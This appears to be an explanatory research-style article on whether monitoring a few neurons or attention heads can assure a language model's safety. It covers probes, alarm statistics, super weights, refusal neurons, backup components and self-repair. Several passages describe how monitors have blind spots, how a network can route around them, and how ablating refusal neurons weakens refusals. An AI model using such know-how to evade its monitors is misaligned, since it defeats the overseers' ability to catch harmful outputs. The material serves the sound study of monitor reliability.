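# Can Monitoring a Few Critical Components Assure the Safety of a Redundant Neural Network?

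## Components, monitors and what assurance means

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes behave in ways their developers trained them to avoid, for instance by helping a user who asks for something dangerous. One kind of safeguard, an internal monitor, checks for this while the model runs. It reads some of the many intermediate values the model computes to produce an answer, and raises an alarm when they resemble the values that accompanied unsafe behaviour in earlier tests. This takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the values anyway.

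The simplest monitor reads a single component, meaning a part of the network that an engineer can measure or alter separately. Suppose researchers find one neuron whose activity rises when the model is about to comply with a harmful request. They measure its usual activity on harmless requests and set a threshold above that level. The monitor then acts as a tripwire: when the neuron's activity passes the threshold, the system blocks the answer or calls for human review. How much safety this can assure depends on the rest of the network, which may have other ways of producing the same answer.

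Real monitors come close to this picture. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) tested one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B as a detector of harmful requests. The neuron caught 95% of them on a benchmark that also contains harmless requests with alarming wording. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate model built for the purpose, caught 83%, but only 5% of its alarms were false, compared with 15% of the neuron's. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) read 16 attention heads, and *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) read 2,500 neurons of a mid-sized Qwen model, about 0.23% of those it counted. All three monitors respond to a harmful request, which is not quite the same as responding to a model that is about to comply with one.

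### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds to it.

A layer has two kinds of working part, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head calculates how much to draw on each of the other positions available to it, then adds the resulting mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes its activation by passing a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream through a simple nonlinear function. It then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by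 that activation, back into the stream. Training sets the weights, which stay the same between requests, while the activations change with every input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the whole arrangement as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ,

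where h(0) is the vector for the input token itself. The sum has a direct consequence for monitoring. An alarm on one neuron sees one term. An alarm on the residual stream sees the total so far, whichever components contributed to it, and the later layers act on the total as well. Nothing in the arithmetic requires a particular term to be large.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it. They replace its activation with zero, its average over many inputs or its value on another input, then let the rest of the run proceed and compare the resulting behaviour with the original. Barez and colleagues use ablation to score a component's necessity, which is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the component is ablated, and its sufficiency, which is the share that remains when everything else is ablated.

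*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that ablation can establish that a component matters without establishing what information it carries. Zeroing five attention heads in a Qwen model cut the log-probability of the right answer to clock-arithmetic questions by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on other kinds of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head carries the instruction to add or subtract, Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The model shifted no more towards the addition answer than it did in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

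Much of the hope of finding one place in a network that determines its safety comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that adding one fixed vector to the residual stream was enough to make chat models refuse harmless instructions. Although such a direction is a single vector, many neurons and heads can write along it.

### From a reading to an alarm

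Most internal monitors are linear probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Let h be the vector of activations at the chosen place. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and adds b:

score = w·h + b.

The alarm goes off if the score exceeds a threshold τ. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Many probes then map the score to a value between 0 and 1 (here 0.82), which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. To fit w and b, researchers run the model on examples they have labelled safe or unsafe and adjust both until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The one-neuron tripwire is a probe in which all but one entry of w is zero.

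Probe designs differ mainly in how they combine scores. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·h over every token of a prompt. Song and colleagues fit one probe to each attention head, keep the 16 most accurate and average their outputs. They also use two thresholds. The model answers normally below the lower threshold and refuses above the upper one. Between the two, the system gradually steers the wording towards refusal.

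The counts below, invented for illustration, come from a test on 1,000 cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe cases | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise no alarm, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise one, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. The share of alarms that are false is a separate measure. It is 18 out of 108 in this test and would be far higher in ordinary use, where unsafe cases are rarer. If one request in 10,000 were unsafe, the same monitor would give about 220 false alarms for every true one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

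Because every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of an unsafe case with a safe one, so the AUROC is 0.83.

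This measure can be high even when a monitor has a blind spot. For example, a monitor might rank 99% of unsafe cases above every safe case, while the other 1% arise through a mechanism it does not read and so score like ordinary safe requests. Its AUROC would be 0.995, but any threshold that avoids flagging safe cases would miss that 1%. Someone who knows how to produce such cases could also produce more of them.

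### Causing, revealing and preventing

A component causes a behaviour if its activation helps to produce it. It reveals the behaviour if its activation differs between cases where the behaviour occurs and cases where it does not. It is a point where the behaviour can be stopped if switching it off prevents the behaviour. People often infer the second and third properties from the first, but the first does not imply either of them.

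Suppose a toy model answers a request whenever the total written along some direction of the residual stream exceeds 1. Head A writes 1.2 whenever the model is going to answer, whether the request is for a cake recipe or something dangerous. Head B also writes 1.2 on the dangerous requests. Head A is a cause of the dangerous answers because it is enough to produce them when B is switched off. But A's activation is the same for the cake recipe, so an alarm based on it would go off for both kinds of request or for neither. Switching A off doesn't prevent the dangerous answers either, because B still brings the total above 1.

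Experiments have found the same separations in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, swapping middle-layer activations changes the answer, although a probe recovers little about the count from them. In the final layer, the probe recovers the count well, but swapping the activations has no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a Gemma model by breaking the activations down into simpler features. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

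Tool use is the most telling case for a narrow monitor. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two neurons were enough to detect when a model failed to call a search engine or calculator it needed, and 2 to 16 were enough to detect unnecessary calls. Random sets of neurons, matched for size and depth, detected the failures almost equally well, and intervening on the neurons that the probe weighted most did no better than controls. Ke and colleagues did change behaviour with a separate set of directions, built from the neurons that write most strongly into the residual stream. In one Qwen model, these directions cut calls to non-existent tools from 53% to 11%, while with random directions the rate was 58%. A few neurons can be enough for detection because the information is available nearly everywhere in the network. Song and colleagues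 likewise found signs of harmful intent at most of the places they probed.

Safety monitors must also account for the difference between a model recognising harm and acting on it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the internal signal of harm can be just as strong when a model complies with a harmful request as when it refuses. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that some attention heads stop signalling harm when such a request succeeds, while others continue. A monitor that relied on the heads that stop signalling would miss the requests it was meant to catch, even though those heads help to produce refusal.

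An alarm only needs a component that reveals a problem. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes for hidden backdoors, some of which reach an AUROC above 0.99 without any account of the mechanism. The same component can also both reveal a problem and change the model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues use the same neurons to detect a harmful request and then to trigger refusal by holding them at their "harmful" level. This cut the average success rate of four attacks on a Qwen model from 24.1% to 2.0%.

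Still, showing that a component is necessary for a behaviour would give more assurance than a correlation, because the behaviour could then be ruled out whenever the component was inactive. Ablation can support a claim of necessity only for the inputs tested. A null result is also weak evidence that the model does not use the removed information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

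### Three meanings of "routing around"

Critics of narrow monitors say that a network can route around them. "Routing around" a monitor refers to three different processes, none of which requires the model to intend to evade anything.

Within a single run, later components may compensate for an ablation by changing their contribution and restoring part of the behaviour, an effect known as self-repair. A monitor that only reads activations does not trigger self-repair, because it does not change the network's computation. Self-repair can still harm monitoring indirectly. It can make an important component look unimportant in the ablation test used to choose what to monitor, and it can defeat a safeguard that responds to an alarm by switching the component off.

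A model may also use a different mechanism on some inputs, even when nobody has intervened and the weights are unchanged. For example, a request in another language might lead to the unsafe answer without much activity in the watched neuron, so the monitor would miss it. Measuring that neuron better would not help, because its activity is already being measured correctly. The remedy is to find the other mechanism or to monitor a place where the mechanisms meet.

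An algorithm can move to different components during training. Barez and colleagues describe such cases and warn that a probe fitted at one stage of training degrades when applied at another. Developers update their models often, so a monitor can become unreliable without any visible fault. Fitting a new probe may recover the signal, but only if someone notices that one is needed.

### What assurance demands

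Assurance is justified confidence that the failure rate lies below a stated bound, with the supporting evidence and assumptions made explicit. A good average test score does not provide this by itself, because it describes performance only on that test. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual engineering form, the safety case, in which evidence and reasoning support each safety claim. For a tripwire, the claim might be that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the cases in which this version of the model complies with a harmful request, for English requests of up to 8,000 tokens.

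The bound in that sentence depends on statistics and the number of cases tested. The range of conditions is easier to neglect. The National Academies point out that learned systems tend to achieve a low overall error by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rate climbs if those cases become common. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of familiar unsafe cases and 60% of unusual ones. If the unusual cases make up 5% of the test, the overall miss rate is about 4%. If they make up half of the unsafe cases in use, the rate is over 30%, even though the monitor has not changed. Kramár and colleagues guard against this by keeping nine error rates separate, including those for short prompts, long prompts, conversations of several turns and deliberate attacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

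The hardest part is giving reasons to think that the tests represent the stated conditions. Attackers look for requests that fail to trip the alarm rather than drawing requests at random. Mathematical proof can't take the place of testing because, according to the National Academies, formal methods do not scale to large networks and verification has to rely on testing. For a tripwire on a few components, the tests would also have to include unsafe answers from every mechanism in the model that can produce them, and nobody has a complete list of those mechanisms for current models.

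## How unevenly importance is spread across components

Some components matter far more than others, which makes monitoring only a few look promising. In at least one language model, removing a single weight out of billions destroys the model's ability to predict text. But results like this depend on what researchers measure, and many of the most important components support language in general rather than any behaviour a safety monitor would look for.

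### Measuring importance

Researchers measure a component's importance directly by ablating it and recording how much some score changes. The score is often the loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gave to the correct next token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For a safety question, the score can be behavioural, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

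Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each, and large models have millions of them. Gradients give a cheaper estimate. Let P(a) be the probability of the model's output when a neuron's activation is a, and let ā be the activation it actually had. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the estimate by replacing the curve P with a straight line through ā, which gives

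P(ā) − P(0) ≈ ā × (slope of P at ā).

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all neurons at once. The estimate is accurate if the curve is nearly straight between ā and 0. When the output is already almost certain, the slope is close to zero and so is the estimate, even if removing the neuron would change the answer.

Both methods also depend on which tokens the researchers score. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked the attention heads of four small models by how much ablating each one raised the loss on arithmetic word problems. Scoring only the final answer left very little to measure, because the models had already stated the answer in their written reasoning and only had to copy it. In two of the models, a single head accounted for 97% and 99.6% of the remaining signal. This ranking was a poor guide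 to which heads the models needed. Deleting heads from the two smallest models according to it left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than using a ranking based on the reasoning itself.

### Heavy tails and concentration curves

Importance has a heavy tail when extreme values turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. A concentration curve makes this visible. Sort the n components from most to least important, so that I(1) is the largest score, and compute the share of the total that the top k components hold:

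C(k) = [I(1) + … + I(k)] / [I(1) + … + I(n)].

Suppose ten components have importance scores of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The top component accounts for 50% of the total, the top two for 70% and the top three for 80%. If all ten were equally important, these figures would be 10%, 20% and 30%. The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, summarizes these cumulative shares as one number, which is 0 when all components are equally important and approaches 1 when one component accounts for everything. It is 0.63 in this example and was between 0.84 and 0.997 for Mishra's answer-only rankings.

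The formula assumes that the effects of separate components add up, but often they don't, partly because later components may compensate for an ablated one. Researchers therefore also remove the top k components together and record the combined effect. A steep curve also doesn't mean that the remaining components are dispensable. When Mishra deleted the lowest-ranked heads first, using the better ranking, accuracy had halved by the time 12% to 15% of the heads were gone.

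Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, compared the sizes of weights in 12 trained models with the bell curve that weights follow at the start of training. In the MLP matrices, the middle 80% of weights still had almost exactly the original shape, while isolated outliers had moved far into the tail. Sorting the weights by size is enough to find these outliers, but only an experiment can show whether they are important enough that removing them matters.

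### Weights and neurons that can disable a model

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that removing individual weights could raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues found these "super weights" by looking for activation spikes during a single run. The weights are in the down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP writes its result back to the residual stream.

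Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in ten models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five models where they used the weight positions reported by Yu and colleagues. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut accuracy on four-option science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to write and still score moderately well on a multiple-choice test.

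In the other five models, which included Qwen, Gemma and newer Llama versions, removing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they chose weights in these models by size and did not look for activation spikes. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a bad guide to its importance. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no measurable effect, even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

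Neurons can be just as critical, but sometimes only as a set. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then switched neurons off cumulatively, starting from the top of the list, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models this took between 3 and 45 neurons, and 3 were enough for a model with 72 billion weights. For two small Llama models, each with four critical neurons, they also tested every combination.

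| Critical neurons switched off | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The effects of removing neurons from the smaller model are far from additive. When its perplexities are converted back into loss, the increases from removing each of the four neurons separately sum to 0.09, while removing all four together raises the loss by 11.4. Anyone who tested the neurons one at a time would have judged all four unimportant.

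A milder form of the same pattern appears in everyday grammar. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used activation times gradient to find neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to be important on the same prompts. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they shift. When they switched off almost all the other neurons in the same layers but kept these six, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, whereas removing all six raised it to 4.56. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

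These small groups account for a limited part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of up to 128 neurons that were both necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution to a prediction. They found such a group for 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. The method may have missed some groups, so the true share could be higher, but the result does not support the idea that most behaviour depends on a few neurons.

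### What the critical components reveal

Super weights would make a poor alarm because their spikes appear whatever the text is about. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, explain the function of one such extreme activation. In Llama-2-7B, a neuron with unusually large weights responds very strongly to the first token of a text and hardly at all to later ones. The first token stands out because it has no earlier tokens to draw on, while attention at later positions averages over several. The neuron's output is concentrated in a few dimensions of the residual stream, and later tokens then direct much of their attention to the first one. This happens even when the text is a string of random tokens. Yu and colleagues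 had traced similar activations to super weights, so the two findings probably concern the same mechanism.

The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified seem equally general. Switching them off in three models of about 70 billion weights reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of programming, mathematics, factual questions and following instructions. In each model, the procedure picked out the same neurons whether the input was English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. Engineers can use these findings to choose which neurons to protect from tampering or hardware faults, but can learn little from them about whether an answer is dangerous.

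The groups that Shilov and colleagues found are more specialised, though not in ways that help with safety. Of the groups they classified using a language model, 42% complete common phrases and 20% suppress particular words. Most of the rest handle formatting, topics, parts of words and grammar. The researchers set aside another 17 neurons as "always on", which were important on more than a fifth of all prompts. The prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, so a group devoted to refusing harmful requests would have had little chance to appear.

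A search for specialised components can still lead to general ones. Mishra tried to isolate neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on matched text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by plain importance raised it by 0.70.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

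Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons behind a single safety behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. A chat model usually shows with its first token whether it will refuse ("Sorry") or comply ("Sure"). Before choosing that token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The researchers define the refusal gap as

F = average logit of refusal tokens − average logit of compliance tokens.

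A positive gap predicts a refusal. The prediction was right for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three families of models.

To find the neurons that produce the gap, they run each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in an altered form that makes the harmful words harder for the model to recognise. The signed importance of neuron n is

I(n) = c(n) × [activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original].

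The factor c(n) is computed from the weights alone. It is the amount the gap rises when the neuron's activation rises by 1, counting only what the neuron adds directly to the final residual stream. Suppose c is 0.2 and the alteration lowers the activation from 5 to 1. The importance is then 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8, so this neuron accounts for a fall of about 0.8 in the gap. A neuron with c = −0.1 whose activation rises from 2 to 6 accounts for a further fall of 0.4. A neuron scores near zero if the alteration barely changes its activation or if its activation barely affects the gap. Liu and colleagues rank neurons by the size of this product, combined over 16 prompts, and then check the top-ranked neurons by ablation.

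In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 neurons out of 350,208 (0.014%) are all in the last fifth of the layers. Copying their activations from a harmful prompt into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests in the test. The table below shows the effect of ablating different numbers of top neurons on 200 harmful prompts not used to select them. The last column divides each reduction by the reduction for 200 neurons.

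| Neurons ablated | Reduction in refusal gap | Share of the 200-neuron effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 3% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 56% |
| 50 | 56.6% | 79% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 90% |
| 200 | 71.3% | 100% |

Ablating 50 neurons from a control set changed the gap by only 0.2%, so the concentration is real. However, the first ten neurons in the ranking had only about a twentieth of the effect of the next ten. If the ranking were correct and the effects added up, the first ten would have had at least as much effect. Either the ranking puts some neurons in the wrong order or the neurons have their effect only in combination. In both cases, the "top ten" would be a doubtful choice of neurons to monitor.

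More importantly, ablating the 50 neurons affected how the model refused much more than whether it refused. The form of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the researchers classified only 3 responses as compliant, and all 3 still contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a statement that the act was illegal and unethical.

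Liu and colleagues describe three layers of safety behaviour, which successive ablations exposed. The outermost is the stock refusal, which disappeared once the first 50 neurons were removed. The second is a plain warning about harm, which survived the removal of 500 neurons. The third is the model's factual knowledge, which it uses to argue against the premise of a harmful request. They infer that the deeper two layers run through attention and the residual stream, where ablating a few neurons has little effect on them.

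Some of the researchers' own results make the deeper layers look less secure. Another 18% of the 520 responses were unclear, and some of these began the requested article or story before changing course. In a separate test on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, the same kind of ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the researchers counted as compliance. A looser definition of compliance would explain the difference, since that test covered only the first 60 tokens and, after ablation, a warning no longer opens like a refusal. But then the figure of 3 in 520 depends heavily on how one classifies the answers.

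The set also differs between kinds of harm. Repeating the search with prompts about suicide produced a list that shared 66% of its neurons with the general one. The most important neuron on the general list was not in the top 500 on the suicide list. Ablating the general set even made refusals clearer on 7 of 17 suicide prompts. If engineers use one mixture of harmful requests to choose which neurons to monitor, some of those neurons could therefore be the wrong ones for another mixture.

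Differences between models are larger still. Ablating the top 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 61% in a comparison run on Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to Gemma-2's rescaling of each layer's output and to later attention, which appears to cancel the neurons' contribution. Two generations of one model family can differ this much, so a monitor that works on one model needs to be tested again on its successor.

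Refusal is also unusual among behaviours. The researchers tested eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and ablation affected only refusal and the tendency to go along with a user's false claims. For the other six, including factual recall and the choice of language, the method found neurons that responded strongly to the relevant change in the prompt, but removing them had no effect. Such neurons might help detect a behaviour, but they do not cause it.

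An alarm on the 50 refusal neurons would detect that the model was about to refuse in its usual words. When the model complies with a dangerous request, those neurons may be as quiet as they are for a harmless one, so the alarm would need a second signal showing that the request was harmful. Activity in the neurons might not indicate harm either. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with cases where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Using 213 sets of closely matched prompts, they measured how the residual stream shifted between requests that a model refused and similar ones that it answered. In six models, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). A probe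 that they trained only on safety refusals also correctly recognised 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases. The two kinds of refusal separate more clearly in later layers, so the choice of layer to monitor is as important as the choice of signal.

### When importance rankings disagree

A team that wants to monitor a few components first has to find them, and different methods can produce different lists. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports fairly reassuring agreement, in one model, between gradient estimates of each head's effect and the effect measured by replacing the head's activation. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, and the two lists of the 20 strongest heads overlapped by 95%. Over all heads, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gradients found the heads with large individual effects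 but ranked the weak ones poorly.

Gradient size is a less reliable guide to a component's importance when components back each other up. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers with 20 components each, either to reverse sequences of numbers or to sort them. Ye ranked the components twice, by the size of the gradient on their weights and by the accuracy lost when ablating them. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting networks the correlation was −0.18, so components with larger gradients tended, if anything, to be less important.

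The mismatches followed a pattern. Some attention heads in the last layer, which Ye calls "hidden heroes", had small gradients although the network depended on them. Other components, mostly in the second layer, had large gradients but seemed dispensable, and Ye calls these "gradient bloats". Ablating one bloat in a sorting network reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a network's bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Ye reports this as a 14-fold excess, which somewhat overstates it because the comparison is with the average single loss rather than the sum of the single losses. Even so, the bloats mattered as a group, as their large gradients suggested, and they looked unimportant because they were ablated one at a time.

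This complicates the usual advice to trust ablation over gradients. The result is also limited evidence about the formula at the start of this section, because Ye used the gradient on the weights rather than activation times gradient. But in large models, simple gradient rankings have also missed critical sets. Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients in each of three 70-billion-weight models, and perplexity rose only modestly, although switching off 3 to 7 of the right neurons was enough to make the models collapse.

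For refusal, the better approach depends on the model. Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons ranked by each method. In Qwen3-4B, their own method reduced the refusal gap by 61%, compared with 52% for the best of three gradient methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, a gradient method did better, reducing the gap by 43% compared with 30% for theirs. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the ten neurons with the largest gradients increased the gap by 32%. An unsigned gradient identifies neurons that strongly affect the gap, whether they increase or reduce it.

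The ranking of single neurons may be mostly noise. Mishra scored neurons in a 1.5-billion-weight model on two halves of the same data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 45 of 50 groups of 100, removing the whole group increased the loss, even though the individual effects of its neurons summed to a decrease. The typical neuron's effect was smaller than the rounding error of the computation. A few neurons have effects well above that error, as the copying example shows, but an engineer can't assume that the next neuron on the list does.

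A monitor's designers can avoid these disputes by choosing neurons only for how well they separate safe from unsafe cases, but they then give up the stronger assurance that comes from showing the neurons are necessary for the unsafe behaviour. To show that, they would have to ablate all the chosen neurons together, on prompts not used to choose them, and find that the unsafe behaviour itself disappears, not just its usual wording.

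## Backup components and self-repair

Ablating all the chosen components together is a fair test only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before. It often doesn't, because later components compensate for the ablation through self-repair.

### A circuit for completing a sentence

The first detailed case comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this. The paper measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

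The mechanism they found in effect lists the names, discards the one that occurs twice and writes the one that is left. Several heads act at the second "John", where they register that the name has occurred before and where. Four "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the next group of heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. The labels give the layer and the head's number within it, both counted from 0. Two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

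Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who should receive the drink. The margin fell by only 5%. When they traced the output again, they found that other heads had taken over the name movers' role, and they named the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". Both negative name movers also suppressed the right name less than before, and head 10.7 now promoted it.

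In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the hand-over on their own set of prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs while removing the name movers lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

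The list of backups is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues identified eight heads but acknowledge that their cut-off was arbitrary. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their 26-head circuit and the whole model differently. After removal, the two margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the whole model must have had components that the circuit lacked.

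### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

To measure the repair, researchers compare two versions of the same ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both. Suppose an ablation changes a component's activation from z to z′. Then

direct effect = logit(z′, all other components held at their original activations) − logit(original),

total effect = logit(z′, later components free to respond) − logit(original).

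The direct effect covers only what the component itself writes towards the answer. The total effect is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, take the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, so removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit actually falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later components have offset 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, and later components have lowered the logit further because they depended on the missing head.

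McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

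Those experiments removed whole layers on a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each model, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the right answer's logit rose. Because the effect varies this much, the 70% figure is only an average for one model and one kind of prompt.

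### Why the output recovers

One cause involves no other component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing but this normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

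change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor makes up more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the method of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, it shrank on 91% of the relevant tokens when they substituted the head's output from other text, and on all of them when they substituted zero.

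Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one, which reads the first, subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Deleting the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. No other component has taken over the lost function, but the formula still gives a self-repair of 0.7x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

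Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these causes in an exact account of the name-completion task. The loss that reaches the output is

H = D − R − B − N.

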